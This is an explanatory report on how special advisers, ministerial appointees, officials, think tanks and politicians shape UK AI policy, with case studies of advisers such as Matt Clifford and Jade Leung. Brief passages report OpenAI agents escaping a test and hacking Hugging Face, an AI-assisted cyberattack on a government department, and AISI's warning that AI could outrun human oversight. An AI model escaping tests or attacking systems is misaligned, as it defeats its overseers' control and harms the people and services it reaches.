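# Special advisers and party-political routes into UK AI policy

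## The kinds of post and what each may do

Ministers set the United Kingdom's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) with advice from political aides, outside experts they have picked personally, permanent civil servants, think tank researchers and fellow politicians. Anyone who wants to shape the policy can aim for one of these posts. The political aides, formally called special advisers ("spads" in Whitehall), are reputed to be closest to the decision, but they also tie themselves to one party and one minister's career. Nobody can tell whether they have more influence over AI policy than the others, and enough more to justify those ties, without first knowing which post each person held.

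The best-known AI advisers to prime ministers were not special advisers. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, held a series of government roles on AI from 2023. In January 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether his latest role, adviser to the Prime Minister on AI, was a direct ministerial appointment or an unpaid special adviser's post. The minister Feryal Clark replied that it was an unpaid direct appointment and that Clifford reported to the Prime Minister and the science secretary (*Matt Clifford*, 2025, on the website Parallel Parliament). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led on AI until the government abolished it in July 2026, also called him a "ministerial direct appointee" in *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024).

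Jade Leung took over as the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and held the post until September 2026. She is not named in the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026), which lists all special advisers in post on 31 March 2026. She is also not among DSIT's direct ministerial appointments in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), a ministerial answer from December 2025. Leung was already chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) stated that she would split her time between AISI and No 10, the prime minister's office. This evidence best fits a civil service post, though the announcement does not specify the type of post.

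Job titles are a poor guide to the kind of post. The Prime Minister's "Expert Adviser on Education and Skills" was a paid direct ministerial appointee, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prime Minister* (2025). A month later, the same minister told Parliament that No 10's "Director of Policy, Delivery and Innovation", which sounds like an official's job, was a special adviser.

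### Five routes

| Post | Who appoints | Party loyalty | Who can dismiss | What ends the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special adviser | A minister, with the Prime Minister's approval | Allowed at work | The minister or the Prime Minister | The minister leaving that office, or a general election |
| Direct ministerial appointee | A minister, after consulting No 10 | Limited; no party role in the job | The minister, or a minister who takes over | The end of the task or term |
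| Permanent civil servant (official) | A department, normally by open competition | Not allowed at work | The department, under employment rules | Resignation, retirement or the end of a contract |
| Think-tank researcher | The think tank | Depends on the think tank | The think tank | The employer's decision, or lack of funds |
| Elected politician | Voters; the Prime Minister for a ministerial job | Expected | Voters; the Prime Minister for a ministerial job | A lost seat; for a minister, also a reshuffle |

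Section 15 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* sets four conditions for a special adviser. A minister must have personally chosen the adviser as their assistant. The Prime Minister must approve the appointment. The Minister for the Civil Service (in practice also the Prime Minister) must approve the terms. The terms must end the job when the minister leaves their current post or at the end of the day after the next general election, whichever comes first. Special advisers are formally temporary civil servants, but they don't have to be recruited through open competition or meet the duties of impartiality and objectivity.

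The Cabinet Office's *Model Contract for Special Advisers* (2026) sets an even earlier cut-off. Employment ends when the pre-election period begins, unless the minister and the Prime Minister both agree that the adviser can stay on. It can also end, normally with three months' notice, if the minister no longer wants the adviser or the Prime Minister withdraws consent. The contract also ends if the minister is sacked or promoted to another department.

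In return the adviser gets a wide remit. Under the Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2024), special advisers may help with any aspect of departmental business, "including expert advice as a specialist in a particular field", which could cover someone appointed mainly for their knowledge of AI. They may do long-term policy work, add party content to speeches that officials have drafted, brief the party and its MPs and, with the minister's permission, talk to the press. The minister can let them see all incoming papers except personnel files and intelligence they aren't cleared to see. They can pass the minister's instructions to officials, ask for data and internal analysis, and hold meetings about advice that is being prepared.

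Section 8 of the 2010 Act sets most of the limits on special advisers. They may not authorise public spending, manage civil servants other than fellow special advisers, or use powers that belong to the government by statute or royal prerogative. The code adds that they may not ask officials to breach the officials' own code. From 1997 to 2007, an order allowed up to three special advisers in No 10 to manage officials, according to *Special adviser appointments and the constitution* by the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works.

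A special adviser has hardly any formal power, but the Institute for Government's *Special advisers* reports that some have more influence within a department than its junior ministers. This is because the secretary of state chose the adviser, whereas the Prime Minister chose the junior ministers, whom the secretary of state may barely know. The adviser's influence depends entirely on the secretary of state, which is why the rules on termination matter so much.

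A direct ministerial appointee is someone a minister picks for a defined task or advisory role without making them a special adviser or an official. Under the UK government's current *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026), the minister can skip open competition but must consult No 10. The role should usually last less than 18 months and, except in very rare cases, be extended by no more than 18 months. It is normally unpaid, and the minister can end it at any time. The government first published such guidance in October 2025, as the minister Nick Thomas-Symonds explained in Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2025), so Clifford's appointments all predate it.

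This post is much like a special adviser's in selection and insecurity, but its terms are different. The appointee is not a civil servant, has no executive authority, and works with a senior official who holds the budget. The post does not authorise party work, and appointees must consult the department before any significant political activity of their own, a rule that Thomas-Symonds restated in Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026). Appointees may also bring conflicts of interest from an outside career. DSIT's terms for Clifford barred him from new investments in AI companies and required him to leave any discussion of a matter in which he had a financial interest. The second condition could exclude an AI investor from discussions of the subject he was appointed to advise on.

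Permanent civil servants, or officials, are appointed on merit and serve whichever government is in office. They can run teams and, with the right delegation, spend money. Departments may also appoint people by exception, without open competition, for up to two years when the need is urgent or short-term, when someone comes on secondment, or when the civil service lacks a highly specialist skill. An AI researcher could easily qualify on the last of these grounds. The Institute for Government notes that in the summer of 2024 the new Labour government used such exceptions for some people whom ministers might otherwise have made special advisers. Although appointed by exception, they were officials and bound by the Civil Service Code.

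Think-tank researchers hold no government post. Ministers cannot hire or fire them, and researchers keep their jobs when a government falls. They have no right to see government papers or attend meetings. Their access is informal, through working groups, consultations and personal contacts. Northern Bridge's *Ministers and the minister's office*, a guide for researchers, advises them to get to know individual officials, because ministers are very hard to contact directly, and to try the special adviser when the issue has a political side.

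Elected politicians include the ministers who take the decisions, though the Prime Minister may also pick ministers from the unelected House of Lords. Backbenchers, the MPs without government jobs, can question ministers, propose amendments and vote, but they don't see the advice that officials give.

### How a decision travels

Officials usually give that advice in a submission, a paper that sets out options and a recommendation for a minister. To see where each of the five posts can act on a submission, suppose a think-tank researcher publishes a proposal that AI companies should report serious accidents with their most advanced models to AISI within three days.

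In this invented case, officials in the AI Taskforce take it up first. The Taskforce is the unit at the centre of government that has run AI strategy since July 2026. It reports to the Cabinet Secretary and the AI minister, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The officials draft a submission with what the Institute for Government's *Making decisions in government* describes as the typical contents: why the minister needs to decide, several options with their risks and benefits, a recommendation, and evidence in an annex. The options are to do nothing, agree a voluntary code with the companies, or place a legal duty on every developer. The officials recommend the voluntary code.

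Officials need clearance from colleagues before they send on a draft submission. Civil Service World's *Submissions of authority* describes a "sign-off gauntlet" that forces a department to agree on a position. This process can weaken an idea even if nobody opposes it. Officials' larger advantage is that they write the list of options. George Eustice, a former environment secretary, warned colleagues never to accept a submission with three options where two make no sense and the third is the one officials want.

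The submission then goes to the special adviser, who may have little time for it. One former adviser told the Institute for Government of receiving between 30 and 50 submissions a day, according to its guide *Handling submissions as a special adviser*. In the invented case, the adviser pays attention to this one because the governing party has promised binding rules. The adviser sees that a voluntary code would break the promise and that a duty on every developer would anger small firms, and asks for a fourth option, a legal duty on the few largest companies. The adviser sends the submission back to the officials with a note, as McAlary and Bryer recommend in *Five tips for Labour's new special advisers*. They also warn advisers against rewriting submissions themselves.

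Under the code, special advisers may comment on officials' advice but "not suppress or supplant" it, so they cannot delete the officials' recommendation. A UK government template from 2011 gave advisers a separate section for comments in their own words, so that the minister could tell the two kinds of advice apart. According to the Institute for Government, some offices send no submission to the minister until a special adviser has approved it. This complies with the code if the adviser only reads the submission and adds comments. But an adviser who can delay an unwelcome paper for months has something close to a veto that few people outside the office would know about.

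A direct ministerial appointee could also advise at this stage, perhaps by telling officials that three days is enough for a first notice but not for a diagnosis. An appointee who can speak to the Prime Minister might do more at the start, by persuading No 10 to ask for the submission.

The minister's private office, a small team of officials who handle the minister's papers and diary, then puts the submission in the red box of evening reading. This step can also shape what the minister sees. David Davis, a former Brexit secretary, complained of layers of summaries, which he called "information control".

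The minister reads the papers and chooses the fourth option. Because the duty affects other departments, the minister writes to the members of a Cabinet committee to ask for their agreement, while the special adviser rings their special advisers. A legal duty also needs legislation, so MPs consider it, and a backbencher wins an amendment that protects whistleblowers. Officials at AISI then design the reporting form, hire the staff and chase the companies that don't reply.

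### Measuring leverage

Leverage means how far a person in a post changes what government decides and does, compared with what would have happened without them. Nobody can rerun history with the person removed, so the comparison has to rest on evidence about four questions:

1. Who proposed the measure?
2. Who decided on it?
3. Who delivered it?
4. What remained after the person left?

Even with every fact known, credit in the invented case is shared. The researcher proposed accident reporting, but the special adviser proposed the version that became law. The minister made the decision with Parliament's consent, and officials carried it out. The statute and the AISI reporting team remain after the minister has moved on and the adviser's contract has lapsed. The adviser's share of the credit depends on whether somebody else would have thought of the fourth option, which was not especially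 clever.

In practice, it is harder to tell who achieved what, and the difficulty varies by post. Departments must normally announce a direct ministerial appointment and publish its terms of reference, and an appointee who leads a review may have a public document to show for it. A special adviser's contribution is typically a comment on a confidential paper or a conversation with the minister. The public record therefore probably overstates appointees' achievements relative to those of special advisers. It is an even poorer guide to the work of anyone whose main achievement was to stop a measure, because there is no result to attribute to them.

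## The record of AI advisers to prime ministers and ministers

Matt Clifford is the easiest adviser to judge by these four questions, because DSIT published a register of his appointments. From August to November 2023 he was Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak's representative for the AI Safety Summit. He then joined the advisory board of AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. After Labour won the 2024 election, he led the review behind the AI Opportunities Action Plan from 22 July to 3 September 2024. On 13 January 2025 he became AI adviser to the new prime minister, Keir Starmer. He was appointed for one year but left at the end of July 2025.

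### The 2023 summit and the founding of AISI

Clifford, one of two representatives Sunak appointed for the summit, told MPs a week afterwards that holding it had been Sunak's decision (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He said that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda, but that they had got more. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI and agreed to produce a report on the state of the science, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Nine developers agreed to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Two more summits would follow.

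Clifford was describing his own work. The agreements are on record, but his share in them is harder to establish. He said he did "a lot of work with the Chinese Government" during the preparations, so he probably deserves some credit for China's signature. Officials continued the rest of the work. The committee's chair kept policy questions for Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official who gave evidence beside Clifford, and Clifford's job ended that Friday.

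Nearly three years after the testing agreement, developers' commitments were still voluntary. Shortly after OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, Chi Onwurah, the new chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister whether these commitments were still enough in a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

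AISI has lasted better, and more than one adviser has been credited with helping to set it up. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, an investigation by a newsletter that is otherwise critical of Clifford, credits him with helping to establish it. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung with "a leading role" in establishing it. Clifford also told MPs that "what is becoming the AI Safety Institute" already had agreements with companies on access to their models, so a team was at work before it had that name. These accounts are compatible, but none of them establishes who first proposed the institute, so it is hard to say whether AISI would exist if Sunak had picked other advisers.

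### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* is better evidence of Clifford's influence, since both his recommendations and the government's replies are public. It makes 50 recommendations on subjects including computing power, data, skills, regulation, AI in public services and support for British AI companies. In DSIT's official response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Starmer wrote that he was "happy to endorse it and take the recommendations forward".

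The government accepted 47 of the 50 recommendations, according to *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, though some reports said it had accepted all 50. DSIT agreed only in part to two recommendations, one for a copyright-cleared collection of British media for training AI and the other for using the immigration system to attract graduates of leading foreign universities. It answered a third, on copyright law, by pointing to a consultation.

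Several of the 47 agreements committed the government to very little. DSIT gave the same reply to six recommendations about data, saying it would "explore how it will take forward this recommendation" while developing a National Data Library. Other agreements were specific, such as the one to create AI Growth Zones, where data centres get easier access to power and planning approval. The government named Culham in Oxfordshire as the first zone.

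The most recent official progress report, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), counted 38 of the 50 actions as met by January 2026. The government had designated five growth zones, put over £100 million into the data library and set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to back British AI companies. However, DSIT was assessing its own work, and its measure was whether the government had met its commitments, some of which were only to explore an idea or publish a plan. It also listed "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" as still to do. *AI report card update* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, pointed out that only half of the recommendations on regulation were met. DSIT had promised in 2025 to consult on a law about the most powerful models and to give AISI a statutory basis. Its progress report a year later included £240 million for AISI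 but no such law.

Some of this would clearly have happened without Clifford. DSIT's progress report includes the launch of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, but on the day the plan came out DSIT already expected researchers to start using it early in 2025. AISI was over a year old when Clifford recommended supporting it. Companies had also announced more than £25 billion of investment in UK data centres between the election and the plan's publication.

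The more unusual ideas are the best evidence of Clifford's influence. He recommended that the government build a headhunting team as good as those of top AI firms, and a year later DSIT reported that it had one, which had helped AISI grow to over 100 technical staff. The Sovereign AI Unit also follows his plan closely. Officials or companies may have suggested these ideas to him during the review, but he chose to present them to a prime minister who had promised to act on them.

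In 2025 Clifford's job as adviser was to push the plan through. He had a team across No 10 and DSIT and an "ambassadorial role" with AI companies (UK government, 2025, *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser*). In June the government's spending review allocated £2 billion to the plan. A week later Clifford announced that he was leaving to spend more time with a sick family member (Nugent, 2025, *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*). He described the work as a year-long "tour of duty" (Hersey, 2025, *UK prime minister's national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down*).

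Clifford's departure did the plan no obvious harm, perhaps because the money was already committed. The technology secretary had set up a unit of officials in DSIT to track delivery, Leung took over as adviser within weeks, and most of the programmes carried on. The plan held up better than was suggested by Maria Luciana, an AI researcher at Cambridge, who told The Stack (2025) that his exit exposed "just how fragile the current architecture is".

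### The copyright recommendation

Clifford's least successful recommendation was to make the UK's copyright rules on text and data mining at least as competitive as the European Union's. Text and data mining means copying large numbers of works so that a computer can analyse them, which developers do to train AI models. Clifford had also argued that AI companies should be free to train on copyrighted content, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*.

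The government had opened a consultation on 17 December 2024, after Clifford's review ended but before the plan came out. Its preferred option was to let developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. The timing is consistent with Clifford having influenced the proposal, but ministers were also hearing the same case from others. Democracy for Sale found that the Startup Coalition, an industry group with funding from Google, lobbied for this option and met ministers about once a month to discuss AI regulation and copyright. Clifford's investment firm, Entrepreneur First, supported the coalition, and its chief operating officer sat on the coalition's board.

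Musicians, writers and media companies objected. The consultation drew 11,520 responses (Wilkins, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, 2026). The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026) that the dispute then held up a data bill, which the Commons and the Lords sent back and forth until the government agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026. When the report came out, the opt-out was no longer the preferred option, though another law firm, Osborne Clarke (2026), noted that every option was still formally open.

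In October 2026 the government had still not chosen one. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to a minister to ask who in government was now responsible for the subject (*AI and copyright*, 2026).

Clifford's position had therefore become the government's stated preference, with the support of an adviser at No 10 and a technology department. That support was not enough once peers were willing to delay a bill over the issue. Clifford had left government eight months before ministers retreated, so the case provides little evidence about whether an adviser still in post could have saved the proposal.

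### Clifford's investments

Clifford advised on AI while he was an investor in it, and critics doubted that he could keep the two roles separate. DSIT first published his outside interests on 10 October 2024, five weeks after he finished the review. The DSIT register listed his direct shareholdings in about 40 companies. When he became the Prime Minister's adviser in January 2025, DSIT added stricter conditions. He had to stay out of public procurement decisions and, until ten weeks after he left, out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions. He also had to try to sell his shares in Faculty, an AI company, for no more than they were worth when he signed. By 24 February he had sold them all.

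Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment* reported in January 2025 that the public register omitted Clifford's seat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund focused on AI. He had joined the board in June 2024, a month before starting the review, and stepped down in the week the newsletter began asking about it. Clifford replied that the role was unpaid and that he had attended no meetings and given no advice on any AI company. DSIT said he had declared all relevant interests to the department in full. The newsletter understood that he had told DSIT about the Hakluyt role, which would mean the department had left it off the register.

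Two months later the newsletter obtained the longer list under freedom of information law. Entrepreneur First, which Clifford co-founded and co-owned, had stakes in 449 technology companies. An unnamed industry source objected to having "one man" with such investments write the policy and then accepting his recommendations the day they came out. Clifford had not responded to the newsletter's request for comment on the list when it published. In January, when asked about Hakluyt, he had said that it was "crucial" to manage any actual or perceived conflict and that he believed DSIT's conditions did so.

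Neither article identifies a decision that Clifford influenced to benefit a company he had invested in. But a plan to spend billions of pounds on AI benefits AI investors as a group, and that conflict of interest remains even if an adviser steps out of discussions about particular companies. Ministers who want an adviser with experience of building AI companies will often face this problem, because such people tend to own shares in them.

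The question came up again in September 2026, when Clifford joined the AI developer Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America (The Stack, *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*). At first he planned to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research with public money. Onwurah's letter called this "a clear conflict of interest". Three days later he resigned as chair so that his new job would not become "a distraction" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). He agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a replacement.

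### Henry de Zoete and Jade Leung

Henry de Zoete's career is weaker evidence for becoming a special adviser than it first appears, because he advised on AI as a civil servant. He was a special adviser to the Conservative education secretary Michael Gove from 2010 to 2013, and later the digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. From 2023 to 2024 he was Sunak's top adviser on AI, which was a civil service post according to Trendall (2026) in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. In March 2026, under Labour, he took another civil service post as a part-time adviser on AI and investment in DSIT.

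His political past may well have helped him win Sunak's trust. A Labour government still hired him, and the Labour MP Josh Simons, until recently a minister, publicly welcomed the appointment. DSIT would not tell Trendall whether it had advertised the job or considered anyone else. De Zoete's effect on policy is less well documented than his career. He was advising Sunak when the government founded AISI, but no published plan carries his name, and nobody outside government can easily compare his advice with what ministers did.

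Leung came to the job from AISI and kept her post there, which gave her the technical team that Clifford had lacked as a part-time outsider at the summit. She also stayed on as adviser when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in 2026, whereas a special adviser to Starmer would have needed a new appointment.

She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 because of "personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, thanked her for building AISI, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK".

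The last of these shows how hard it is to assign credit. Clifford's plan recommended growth zones, and the government adopted the idea and named the first site, seven months before Leung became adviser. She may have done a great deal to turn the idea into five designated zones, but she did not propose it, and officials, local authorities and energy companies had to do much of the work. A minister's farewell tribute is also weak evidence of how much credit each person deserves.

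The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser "in due course". On 22 October, EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026) summarised a Guardian report that Burnham was looking for an AI adviser for the No 10 policy unit. The adviser's brief covered AI's effect on jobs, especially for new graduates, the most advanced models, and AI in public services. It is unclear whether this is Leung's old post or a more political one. No appointment appears to have been announced by early December.

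### Special advisers who worked on AI

Clifford, de Zoete and Leung all got close to a prime minister without a political post. Special advisers do work on AI, but usually for the minister in charge of it. Kirsty Innes became special adviser to Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, in 2025. That September, she drew public attention for posts she had written in February and later deleted. In one, the Guardian reported, she said AI companies would never have to compensate creative workers for training on their content. In another, she called the likely outcome "a bitter pill to swallow for some", according to Jackson (2025), in *UK Tech Secretary's Adviser*. Campaigners for musicians and writers were alarmed that someone with this view was advising Kendall on the subject.

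The posts are evidence of what Innes thought before she was appointed, but not of what she told Kendall. Six months after the row, Kendall's department dropped its preference for the opt-out. If Innes had argued for keeping it, she lost. She could equally have advised Kendall that the policy was finished and should go, a real contribution that nobody outside the office would hear about.

Departments can refuse freedom of information requests about how ministers formed a policy if they judge that the public interest favours secrecy. Special advisers' work mostly comes to light through leaks, memoirs and official inquiries, which cover quarrels and crises more than routine advice. The lack of a special adviser with a record like Clifford's is therefore weak evidence that special advisers have less influence on AI policy.

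Case histories are also biased towards success. Most of what the public knows about these advisers' achievements comes from the advisers or the government that appointed them, and neither has much reason to publicise advice that ministers ignored. Clifford's defeat on copyright is well documented only because he made the recommendation in a published plan and DSIT had to reply in print. The public record would show only his many successes if he had made it in a private note to Starmer.

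## The record of officials, think tanks and elected politicians

Officials' advice is as private as special advisers', so officials probably also have more influence than the public record shows. Their careers are easier to follow. Ollie Ilott, for example, has worked near the top of AI policy since AISI began.

### Officials who stayed

Ilott came to AI as a generalist. The government's biography of him, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists research at the Institute for Government, work on Brexit from 2017 to 2020 and leadership of the strategy team in the Cabinet Office's COVID Taskforce. He also ran the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office before becoming AISI's founding director. In August 2025 he became interim director general for AI at DSIT, one rank below the head of the department. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim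 director* reported that a former head of AI at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, would replace him at AISI.

Ilott's brief then grew to include online harms, quantum technology, engineering biology and robotics, according to London Tech Week's conference biography, *Ollie Ilot*. Within three weeks of DSIT's abolition in July 2026, he had a new job as the director general in charge of the AI Taskforce (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

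No well-known proposal carries Ilott's name, and ministers took the decisions. The strongest part of his record is running AISI in its first years, and the institute has outlasted the department that housed it. When he left AISI he became the official who oversaw it, whereas Clifford had no formal role in his own plan after he resigned. It is harder to say how much of this depended on Ilott, since another able Whitehall generalist might have built much the same institute.

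Other officials have also stayed with the subject. Sam Cannicott led the Office for AI while it worked on a white paper on regulation and set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, AISI's predecessor. He later became interim director for AI opportunities, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Sam Cannicott*. Oliver Jones was private secretary to two prime ministers, worked on the 2023 summit and went on to lead international AI policy, according to the OECD's *Oliver Jones*. But these officials' biographies are easy to find because they stayed, and the sample leaves out those who worked on AI for a year and then moved to pensions or prisons. Ilott's path from Brexit to Covid to AI shows how readily the civil service moves good people between subjects.

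### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. No 10 published it the next afternoon, which is unusually soon for advice from officials.

The directors told Burnham that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. They wrote that the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, with no human involved, "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Their examples included OpenAI, which had valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they added that nobody knows how to make a model consistently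 act as its developers intend. They concluded that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this.

On 30 November Burnham read that conclusion aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. He warned of a dangerous tipping point and said that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, set out his plans. Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting and offer its expertise to other countries.

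Burnham's diagnosis plainly comes from AISI. He kept the directors' caveat when he quoted them but dropped it in his written statement, which described the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point". The sequence suggests that two officials supplied the technical case for the prime minister's position and that he trusted it enough to put it to Parliament in their words, which is more influence than most advisers of any kind can show.

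The letter is dated a Sunday and Burnham spoke on the Monday, but that doesn't show that the letter changed his mind. A Cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 presidency normally take longer than a night to arrange, so he had probably settled on much of the policy before he received the letter. The directors may have written it to support an announcement that was already coming. The Prime Minister's Office also mentioned conversations with AISI "over recent days", in which they could have made the same case earlier.

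Burnham had other reasons to act. On the Saturday he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research. The week before, a cyberattack apparently helped by AI had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. In September he had acknowledged in the Commons that AI posed "risks to national security", as AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported.

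Leaders in other countries had already endorsed the principle. In the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, 22 leaders and foreign ministers declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Six governments signed a further declaration on 9 November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Britain is not listed as a signatory to either, so Burnham may have been catching up with other governments as much as following his own officials.

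Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him or his team. Burnham's view later changed, and AISI probably contributed to this over several months, alongside events that would have alarmed any prime minister.

The letter's two signatories had very different careers. Burnikell is a career official who worked on the Homes for Ukraine scheme and was head of safety in the Foundation Model Taskforce before it became AISI (*Nate Burnikell*, his government biography). Trendall reported that De Zoete, the former special adviser, returned as a civil servant only in March 2026. The letter is good evidence that an official's post is valuable, but weaker evidence for spending a whole career in the civil service.

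### Two think-tank proposals

In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, the former Labour prime minister's think tank, proposed a national AI laboratory called Sentinel. Its staff would research and test safe AI, and provide the expertise for a British regulator and later an international one. Five months later the government launched AISI. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers asked it to test advanced models, do safety research and share information, but ruled out making it a regulator.

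The government therefore adopted something close to the laboratory but left out the link to regulation. It is doubtful how much credit the think tank deserves for the laboratory, because the government had announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April, two months before the Sentinel proposal came out, and Cannicott's team was already setting it up. It is unclear who took Sentinel into government, or whether anyone needed to. The proposal may have helped make a more ambitious institute respectable, particularly as it came from a Labour figure while the Conservatives were in power, but that would be a much smaller contribution than inventing AISI.

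The lack of statutory powers to obtain AI models has since become a practical problem. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Two months later *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of these powers among ten gaps in the rules.

A second proposal has made no progress so far. In June 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, urged the government to build a system for reporting AI incidents so that ministers would hear of failures early. Two years later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter about the Hugging Face hack, Chi Onwurah still had to ask Narayan what reporting requirements existed and whether they were adequate. The lack of mandatory incident reporting was another of the ten gaps that MPs identified in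 November.

The two ideas probably fared differently more because of what each required than because of their quality. A prime minister can set up a laboratory with money and staff, but a duty to report incidents needs a law, parliamentary time and ministers willing to annoy companies they are also asking to invest. The duty could still be adopted, since one of Burnham's four guardrails is that developers should report incidents quickly. If it is, it will be hard to separate the think tank's influence from the effect of the incidents themselves.

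Think tanks also supply government with people. Ilott was a researcher at one before he became an official. Laura Gilbert founded the data science team in No 10 and left in January 2025. She then spent one day a week on secondment to the Tony Blair Institute and another to DSIT as an expert adviser, according to OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert*. A researcher with that kind of access can advise government directly, without relying on a minister to read a report. But Gilbert had the access after more than four years inside No 10, and her secondments came too late to explain what happened to Sentinel.

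### Narayan and the July 2026 reorganisation

Kanishka Narayan entered Parliament in 2024 and joined DSIT in the September 2025 reshuffle. In March 2026 he was still a parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest rank of minister, and was answering written questions about AISI. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes one of his replies. In July Burnham made him the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, so he takes part in its meetings without being a full member.

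His promotion came with a large reorganisation. Burnham abolished DSIT, which Sunak had created in February 2023, and moved most of its work to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade under Jonathan Reynolds. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that online safety and digital work went to other departments and that Liz Kendall left her post as technology secretary. Responsibility for AISI moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which brings together No 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office. Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, and the AI Taskforce also sit there. The government modelled the taskforce on the pandemic-era Vaccines Taskforce, a small unit with a direct line to the Prime Minister.

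| Who | Kind of post | Reports to |
|---|---|---|
| Kanishka Narayan, AI minister and ministerial lead of the Taskforce | Elected politician | The Prime Minister |
| Lord Vallance, chair of the Taskforce | Appointed chair; formal category unclear | The Prime Minister |
| Antonia Romeo, Cabinet Secretary | Official | The Prime Minister |
| Ollie Ilott, director general of the Taskforce | Official | Romeo and Narayan |
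| Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors of AISI | Officials | The Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |

This puts several people close to Burnham and leaves some doubt about who is in charge. Narayan leads the Taskforce and Vallance chairs it, but Vallance doesn't report to Narayan. If they disagree, Romeo has to find a compromise before Burnham hears about it, or Burnham has to choose between them. Narayan's post also spans Reynolds's department and the Cabinet Office.

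Vallance has taken several of these routes. He was the government's chief scientific adviser, an official's post, from 2018 to 2023, and then science minister under Starmer. He stepped down in July 2026, citing personal reasons, and returned within days as chair of the Taskforce. Saran (2026), in *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*, called this a rethink on AI. Vallance no longer has a minister's formal powers, but he now advises the Prime Minister directly on AI. Whether this gives him more influence depends on how often Burnham takes his advice.

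Narayan's influence over the largest decisions is uncertain. Burnham himself questioned the heads of the AI companies, announced the compact and became chair of the new Cabinet committee. There is no good evidence on whether Narayan pressed for the reorganisation that raised his post or only benefited from it. Only one of 650 MPs got the job, so his two-year rise is weak evidence of the prospects of the next person who stands for Parliament hoping to shape AI policy.

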